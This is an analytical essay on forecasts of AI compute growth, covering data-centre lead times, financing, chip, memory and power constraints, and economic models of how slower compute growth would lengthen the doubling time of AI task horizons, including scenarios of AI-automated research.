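Edelman and Ho estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. With an extra year of delay it takes 3.9, and growth falls to 1.8-fold a year. In general, if compute has a log growth rate of $g$ and each tenfold increase adds $d$ years of delay, the new rate is

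$$g' = \frac{g}{1 + g\,d/\ln 10}$$

Growth at this lower rate would bring OpenAI's compute to $1 trillion in 2032 instead of 2030. Edelman and Ho get a date of around 2035 because they let the delays accumulate. One way to reproduce their date is to assume that investors wait out the full extra lead time at every round. If rounds start a year apart and each raises compute 2.2-fold, then after $x$ tenfold increases the rounds are $1+dx$ years apart. The time needed for $X$ tenfold increases is

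$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 2.2}\left(X + \frac{d\,X^2}{2}\right)$$

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion requires 1.82 tenfold increases, which take 10.2 years when $d$ is 1. Growth in this version keeps slowing, to about 1.3-fold a year by the end, so it is no longer exponential.

Edelman and Ho put the added delay at around a year in one place and eight months in another, and consider four months plausible. The table shows when OpenAI's compute would reach $1 trillion in each case, counting from mid-2025:

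| Delay added by each tenfold increase | Rounds overlap | Investors wait at every round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2030 |
| 4 months | 2031 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 2032 | 2034 |
| 1 year | 2032 | 2035 |

Whether investors really wait therefore matters as much as how long construction takes.

### What has happened since 2025

The estimates of construction time have held up well. Epoch AI now gives a build time of 2.1 years for gigawatt-scale data centres, within Edelman and Ho's range. That figure runs from the first visible construction until the site reaches a gigawatt, so it excludes earlier planning and permits. Build times for individual sites in Epoch AI's data-centre database ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the shortest was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

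Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Colossus 2, with computing power now equal to that of 1.5 million H100 chips, is slightly ahead of that trend. Known plans for later years fall behind the trend. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, when the trend would reach about 5 million. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects the equivalent of 5.1 million for that site in late 2028, when the trend would reach about 14 million.

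Data centers typically take two years to build, so most sites that will reach a gigawatt by the end of 2028 must already be under construction. The shortfall is therefore a warning sign. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only about 44% of the world's AI compute, and a developer as fast as xAI could still start a record-breaking site in 2027.

Growth at the labs has not slowed as forecast so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI. That is faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho expected to slow. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then 1.9. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and reaching 12 gigawatts would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025. Anthropic's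 compute spending reportedly doubled from $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, and its bill for the third was close to $10 billion.

Labs have avoided some lead times by renting compute. In Edelman and Ho's table, renting is enough only for investments below $30 million, but in 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A lab can grow quickly by renting chips that another company has already installed, but the industry as a whole can't. The lead-time argument therefore applies better to the world's total compute than to any one lab's, at least until the leading labs have rented most of what others will offer them.

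Lenders have also waited less than Edelman and Ho expected. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged. Lenders are releasing the largest part, $34.5 billion, in about 16 stages, but they pay as the chips arrive, without waiting to see what earlier chips earn, so the rounds overlap. Nvidia has been more cautious about OpenAI's planned 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio. Its guarantee now backs an initial phase of 4.25 gigawatts, according to Lilly's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (2026).

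Spending plans have risen too. Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI told investors in February that its compute would cost around $600 billion, then raised the figure to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Construction times evidently didn't stop companies from raising their budgets by half within a year, although higher memory prices explain some of the increase.

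Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect spending of $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth to 2030. This forecast is consistent with a slowdown caused by lead times, but it is weak evidence because analysts have so often underestimated AI capex.

### Chips, memory, power and financing

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast in *Datacenters 2027* that companies will add 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, and warn that chips could then become the main shortage. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 gigawatts. They reply that just 40 of the campuses due in 2027 account for more than 24 gigawatts, and that most of these are over half finished. Chip supply is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the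 second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Memory is already scarce, as its rising price shows. TrendForce forecasts that memory will take 68% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, which suggests that the shortage will last at least that long. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel, who co-wrote *Datacenters 2027*, names memory and processor chips as the main limits by 2030.

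People disagree most about power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of average US generation, but would be 90% of Britain's. Patel thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year and does not expect power to hold AI back. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) calls grids the real bottleneck, citing an International Energy Agency report that supply is barely keeping up. Both could be right, since a country can have enough electricity overall while individual sites wait for a grid connection. On these figures, a national shortage in the United States before 2030 looks unlikely.

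Companies have largely reached the limit of what they can pay for from their own operations. Epoch AI estimates that capex at the five largest American cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, so capex should have overtaken cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On the same trends, this would happen at Alphabet in early 2027, at Meta later that year and at Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

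According to an article in The Information, capital has become the primary bottleneck, with a gigawatt of capacity costing as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because lenders were willing to fund Anthropic's chips. They charged 5.75% on most of the debt, which Broadcom backs, and 8.5% on the riskiest part, which Broadcom doesn't back. This is good evidence about 2026 but weaker evidence about later years, because Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion on this one deal, and few suppliers can make many promises of that size.

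### Can the trend last until 2030?

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, concludes that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue until 2030. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion. In November 2026, Epoch AI still said on its dashboard that these trends appeared set to continue through 2030.

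This conflicts with Edelman and Ho less than it seems to. *AI in 2030* examines whether growth is feasible if investors keep paying, and it lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely causes of a slowdown, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy. It also concerns training runs, which can grow faster than a lab's total compute by taking a larger share of it. Edelman and Ho accept this, but in 2025 they thought it could sustain fivefold growth for only another year or two. The remaining disagreement is about 2028 to 2030, when clusters would approach $300 billion, the level at which Edelman and Ho's table shows a need for new chip factories. Because those factories have lead times of four to five years, companies would have had to commit to them by 2026.

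In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) puts the turning point at about 2028 because of the cost of training systems. He compares the chips used for GPT-4 in 2022 with those planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Over those four years, computing power rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, while the cost of a training system rises 2.35-fold a year. Continuing that trend would require a $140 billion system in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and a $770 billion system in 2030, which he thinks nobody will fund unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

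Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov estimates at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years. At Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49-fold a year, it would take 19 years. A commenter who started from chip production instead of budgets expected growth of 1.56-fold a year, or 17 years for the same increase. Another expected a shortage of chip factories around 2028 even if investors kept paying.

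Nesov adds that text will run out at about the same time. Mixture-of-experts models need less compute but more data. He estimates that one trained on the 2028 system would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens (units of text), whereas Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023. *AI in 2030* predicts that synthetic data, images and video will make up the difference.

The commercial condition looks easier to meet than it did when Nesov wrote. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, so investors may keep raising budgets after 2028. Nesov also expected Abilene to have computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's projection of 1 million by November.

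His 2028 system would need the equivalent of 15 million H100s, about three times as many as the New Mexico site should have by the end of that year. Construction could slow the largest training runs before funding does, unless labs train across several sites, which *AI in 2030* predicts will become more common.

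## Doubling times if compute growth slows

If compute growth slows, the time horizon's doubling time will lengthen, but how much depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months, and then spending on compute starts to grow no faster than the economy. The doubling time rises to about 12 months if algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and to about 26 months if their progress slows in proportion to compute. Forecasters disagree mainly about how heavily new methods depend on experiments, and whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments.

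### The ideas-production equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Whitfill and colleagues use a version in which experimental compute, $E$, is the only input:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

As before, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much running more experiments speeds up progress. If it is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the rate of improvement, and if it is 0.5, the rate rises by only 41%. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, the same experiments produce half the percentage gain once algorithms are twice as efficient.

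Dividing by $A$ gives the log growth rate of efficiency:

$$g_A = k\,\frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

More experiments raise this rate, and past progress lowers it. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that $g_A$ itself changes at a log rate of $\lambda g_E - \beta g_A$. When algorithms improve slowly, this is positive and progress speeds up. When they improve quickly, it is negative and progress slows down. Progress settles where the two terms cancel:

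$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

In this steady state, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how fast experimental compute grows, not on how much there is. A lab that held its experimental compute at today's level would keep finding improvements, but the yearly percentage gain would fall towards zero.

### Why horizon growth follows compute growth

Putting the steady state into the growth equation from earlier gives $g_Y = r\,(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}g_E)$, where $r$ is the capability return. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the same rate $g$, then

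$$g_Y = r\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

If the return is constant, every factor multiplying $g$ is constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the horizon's growth rate and doubles the horizon's doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's $\lambda/\beta$. With that value and a return of 0.454, compute growth of 3.9-fold a year makes the horizon grow at a log rate of 1.20 a year and double every 6.9 months. This is very close to METR's trend for 2019–2025, although the estimate of 0.95 counts research staff as an input along with compute.

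Past trends don't show whether the causal claim is true, because compute and algorithms improved together. Whitfill and colleagues derive the proportionality by assuming that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. They call this assumption contestable and adopt it partly because it is simple.

They also ignore the time it takes to reach the steady state, because inputs are growing so fast that half of any gap closes within months. This is reasonable today, since the gap's half-life is about five months with $\lambda$ at 1 and compute growing fivefold a year. But the half-life is inversely proportional to compute's growth rate, so it would be about 19 months if compute grew 1.54-fold a year. In a deep slowdown, algorithms would keep benefiting from the earlier boom in experiments for several years.

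### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the result to OpenAI. They estimated its research and training compute for 2018–2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, converting dollars into operations with some guesswork about chips and prices. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate.

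On this path, compute roughly follows its old trend until 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies.

The forecast's inputs are out of date because OpenAI has since raised its projected compute spending. But a larger total doesn't necessarily delay the slowdown, because the forecast depends on how fast spending grows after 2028.

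The horizon has also grown faster than projected. Seven-month doublings from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would give a 40-hour horizon in January 2028 and a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) in early 2029. Models reached about 40 hours by November 2026. Even if the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would reach one month around January 2028, before the projected slowdown had much effect. The four-year delay probably no longer applies to that milestone, but the reasoning behind it still applies to longer horizons.

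### Why harder milestones slip further

A slowdown can't delay a milestone that models have already passed. Suppose horizon growth falls to a fraction $f$ of its old rate on some date. A milestone that was due $x$ years after that date now takes $x/f$ years, so the delay is

$$x\left(\frac{1}{f}-1\right)$$

If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 slips by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 slips by four.

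Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring a longer task. For Claude Mythos Preview, Todd expected a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. By those estimates, the 80% horizon is 2.7 doublings behind the 50% horizon, or 19 months at the old pace. If growth halves before models reach a given task length even at 50% success, the gap becomes 38 months.

Falling returns lengthen the delay because each doubling of the horizon takes more effective compute than the last, so a given milestone requires more growth in compute, and more of that growth has to happen after the slowdown. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that returns fall as compute grows, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven. They therefore treat the delays in their main forecasts as a lower bound if returns are falling and an upper bound if they are rising.

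Models have already reached that horizon, so the version with falling returns was much too pessimistic about it. Returns could still be falling if something else, such as reinforcement learning, sped up progress at the same time. But in 2025, extending the trend would have given a better forecast than using the falling-returns curve.

### More researchers, or more compute for final runs

People also contribute to algorithmic progress, so Whitfill and colleagues tried adding research labour, $L$. They replaced $E$ with $E^{1-\alpha}L^{\alpha}$, a standard formula in which each input has a fixed percentage effect. The steady state becomes

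$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\big[(1-\alpha)\,g_E + \alpha\,g_L\big]$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.67, which makes labour matter twice as much as compute, and assumed OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute initially grows fivefold a year, the formula gives 44%. The difference is small because training compute still raises the horizon directly and staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

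*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites faster staff growth at the leading labs, at two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. If staff kept growing that fast through the slowdown, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by 38–41%. However, investors who stopped raising compute budgets would be unlikely to keep paying for such rapid hiring. If staff growth halved too, horizon growth would fall by the full 50%.

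Labs could also let training compute grow faster than experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues show that proportionality still holds exactly if the ratio of experimental to training compute equals $\lambda/\beta$. They find this plausible, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's 2024 budget, where the ratio was about nine to one. The result therefore depends on the two kinds of compute growing at similar rates.

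A lab could exploit this for a while. If it raised the share of compute for final training runs from 10% to 50% over five years, while its total compute grew 1.54-fold a year, the formula implies its horizon would grow about a quarter faster during those years. But it would end up with little more than half the experimental compute it would otherwise have had, and its algorithmic progress would be slower for some time afterwards.

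### When AI does the research

The assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Dropping that assumption can change the forecast substantially.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount of research they can do rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, because better methods let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. If experiments never held them back, research effort would be proportional to $A$, and the ideas-production equation would become

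$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress then speeds up if $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same test, and the estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI is just under the threshold. If experimental compute is also necessary and stays fixed, the exponent becomes $\alpha\lambda - \beta$. With $\alpha$ at 0.67, $\lambda/\beta$ would have to exceed 1.5 for progress to speed up. The forecast therefore depends as much on how easily thinking can replace experiments as on how fast ideas get harder to find.

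Little evidence exists on this question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without growth in staff or compute. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

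- the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% rise in research effort, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- the rise in research effort for each extra ECI point, which is the unknown
- the ECI points gained for each log unit of effective compute (a 2.7-fold increase), which they put at 6.5

The product exceeds 1 if an extra ECI point raises research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or 15%. They estimated the actual increase by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They used reports from Anthropic's staff of becoming about four times as productive, or 9% per point, but consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues only that the gain for individual Anthropic researchers is plausibly above twofold. A twofold gain would be 4% per point.

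The 15% threshold is itself uncertain. The 6.5 comes from comparing different models, so it probably includes the effect of better methods, the bias described earlier. Within families of Llama models, each log unit of compute added only about 4 points. On the other hand, Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year, not threefold. Each change moves the threshold a long way:

| ECI points per log unit of compute | Efficiency gain per year | Threshold per ECI point |
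|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 3× | 15% |
| 4 | 3× | 25% |
| 6.5 | 10× | 7% |
| 4 | 10× | 12% |

The 9% estimate exceeds the threshold in only one row, but it is not far below it in the last. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each extra point to be growing. In a METR note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill also derived the proportionality result, which holds only until such an acceleration begins.

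Below the threshold, feedback amplifies growth in compute and staff but can't replace it. If both grew half as fast, the equations of Cunningham and colleagues imply that algorithmic progress would eventually be half as fast too, as long as the strength of the feedback stayed constant. AI assistance could therefore make research much faster while the rate of algorithmic progress stayed proportional to growth in compute and staff. It would stop being proportional only if the feedback kept getting stronger or crossed the threshold.

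### Forecasts in which compute matters less

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are much less worried about a shortage of compute. In their simulation, fully automated software research, together with 5% automation in other kinds of research, leads to a singularity within six years. Part of the effect comes from an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent the singularity if automation spreads fast enough. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it doesn't show how a slowdown in compute would affect the years before that.

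Kwa's simple model for METR (2026) covers those years. In it, researchers work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do, so when AI can do a share $f$ of the tasks, the labour of $L$ people counts as $L/(1-f)$. Raising $f$ from 50% to 99% multiplies effective labour by 50. But labour has a small exponent in the model, and at a typical value of 0.2, the 50-fold increase would make research only 2.2 times as fast.

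In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold a year, and then gradually more slowly. Even so, in his median result AI can do more than 99% of AI research work in 2032. In most simulations, algorithms become between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. The model doesn't use time horizons, but with a return of 0.454, its growth in effective compute would imply that they double every 7 to 12 months or so on average. The slowdown in compute has a modest effect here, partly because algorithms start out improving fivefold a year and partly because compute doesn't slow very much.

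Experiments with AI agents are less encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people kept finding more. If AI researchers mostly use up the easy ideas, adding more AI researchers won't make up for the experiments lost to slower compute growth.

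Another obstacle is that some methods only help in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that three scale-independent methods gave a combined 3.5-fold gain in a small model, while scale-dependent methods can give gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. According to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarises work by Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent methods account for less than 10% of the improvement when extrapolated to 2025. If this continued, labs with fixed compute would lose most of their usual source of progress, however many AI researchers they had.

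But labs may have found so many methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab short of compute would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Past progress would then make algorithms seem more dependent on scale than they are. Forethought thinks scale-dependence can support arguments for or against rapid software progress, depending on the rest of the model.

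### What a tenfold cut would do

Cutting compute would slow AI progress more than slowing compute growth would, but here too progress would fall by a smaller proportion than compute. A lab that lost 90% of its chips would keep its trained models and everything it had learned about algorithms.

To see how much it would lose, treat training as one continuous run. Let $M$ be the effective compute that has gone into the lab's best model and $T$ the number of operations it can spend on training each year, so that

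$$\frac{dM}{dt} = A\,T$$

Now compare two labs that both stop adding compute, one at its present level and the other at a tenth of it. Once each settles into steady growth, $M$ and $A$ rise at the same rate, which makes $M$ equal to $AT/g_A$. When the smaller lab reaches the same $M$ as the larger one, it must have better algorithms to make up for its smaller $T$. Further improvements are then harder to find, and the lab also has fewer experiments to find them with. Combining this with the ideas-production equation, the smaller lab progresses more slowly by a factor of

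$$10^{(\lambda+\beta)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the factor is 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5, 5 when $\beta$ is 1 and 6.3 when $\beta$ is 2. Advances that would take the larger lab one year would take the smaller lab about four to six years. If $\lambda$ is 1, so that research slows as much as compute falls, the factor is 10 whatever $\beta$ is.

This calculation supports both sides to some extent. Rapid progress in software could continue with a tenth of the compute, but far more slowly. The true slowdown could be worse, because the formula assumes labs can always keep improving an old model, but they sometimes have to train a new one from scratch to use a new design.

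### Does the faster trend since 2024 contradict proportionality?

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, the faster trend should have come with faster growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply that compute grew 3.9-fold a year while the horizon doubled every seven months. With the same constant, the recent trends would require:

| Doubling time of the horizon | Compute growth needed |
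|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.9× a year |
| 165 days (older tasks) | 5.7× |
| 131 days (newer tasks) | 9× |
| 3.6 months | 14× |

Nothing suggests that compute has grown ninefold a year, let alone 14-fold. By OpenAI's own figures, its data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that raw US AI computing capacity grew somewhat more than threefold in both 2024 and 2025. These totals include compute for serving users, so research compute could have grown faster, but hardly ninefold a year. Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may even have slowed, since a speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* thinks it is probably no longer fivefold a year.

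So the constant has changed, although the gap is only modest for the 165-day trend, which is again the fairest comparison. The later figures are harder to explain without a higher return, a new source of progress such as reinforcement learning, or AI systems doing a growing share of the research.

If reinforcement learning raised the return on compute once, horizon growth could still be proportional to compute growth, with a larger constant. Slower compute growth would then stretch a 3.6-month doubling time by the same factor as a seven-month one. But if the constant can nearly double within a few years for reasons outside the model, forecasters shouldn't assume it will stay fixed for the next ten. AI-assisted research would undermine the result more, because it adds the kind of labour that the model leaves out.

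### Scenarios from a seven-month doubling time

The scenarios below start with compute growing fivefold and algorithms improving 3.5-fold each year, while the horizon doubles every seven months. These figures imply a return of 0.41, slightly below the measured 0.454.

Spending then grows only as fast as output. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year and the world economy grows 3.4% a year, compute grows 1.54-fold a year. Its log growth rate falls from 1.61 to 0.43, a factor of 3.7. This is in line with *Slowdown After 2028*, which forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. The last column of the table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes in five years.

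| Scenario | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Return | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs unchanged | 5× | 3.5× | 0.41 | 7 months | 380× |
| Only compute slows | 1.54× | 3.5× | 0.41 | 12 months | 33× |
| Algorithms slow partly, as research staff keep growing 1.6-fold | 1.54× | 2× | 0.41 | 18 months | 10× |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 1.54× | 1.4× | 0.41 | 26 months | 4.9× |
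| The same, with a return rising 10% a year | 1.54× | 1.4× | 0.41 to 0.67 | 26, falling to 16 months | 7.7× |
| The same, with a lower return | 1.54× | 1.4× | 0.30 | 36 months | 3.2× |

A 40-hour horizon would grow to more than seven working years after five years of unchanged growth. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, the horizon would reach about five weeks.

The 12-month and 26-month rows could both be right at different times. If compute growth dropped suddenly and $\lambda$ were 1, algorithms would at first keep improving at the old rate, and the horizon would double every 12 months. The doubling time would lengthen to about 19 months after one year, 22 after two and 25 after five. Over those five years, the horizon would grow 7.3-fold, compared with 4.9-fold if the doubling time were 26 months from the start. Someone who looked at the trend soon after the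 slowdown could easily conclude, wrongly, that algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute.

If the slowdown began from the recent 3.6-month doubling time instead, and capability growth slowed in proportion to compute growth, the doubling time would lengthen to about 13 months. That is slower than the old seven-month trend, even though progress would start out almost twice as fast.

If the return stays the same, algorithms would have to improve 11.5-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold for the horizon to keep doubling every seven months after such a slowdown. The 11.5-fold rate is a little above Ho's best guess for the current rate, but labs would have to sustain it while experimental compute grew only 1.54-fold a year.
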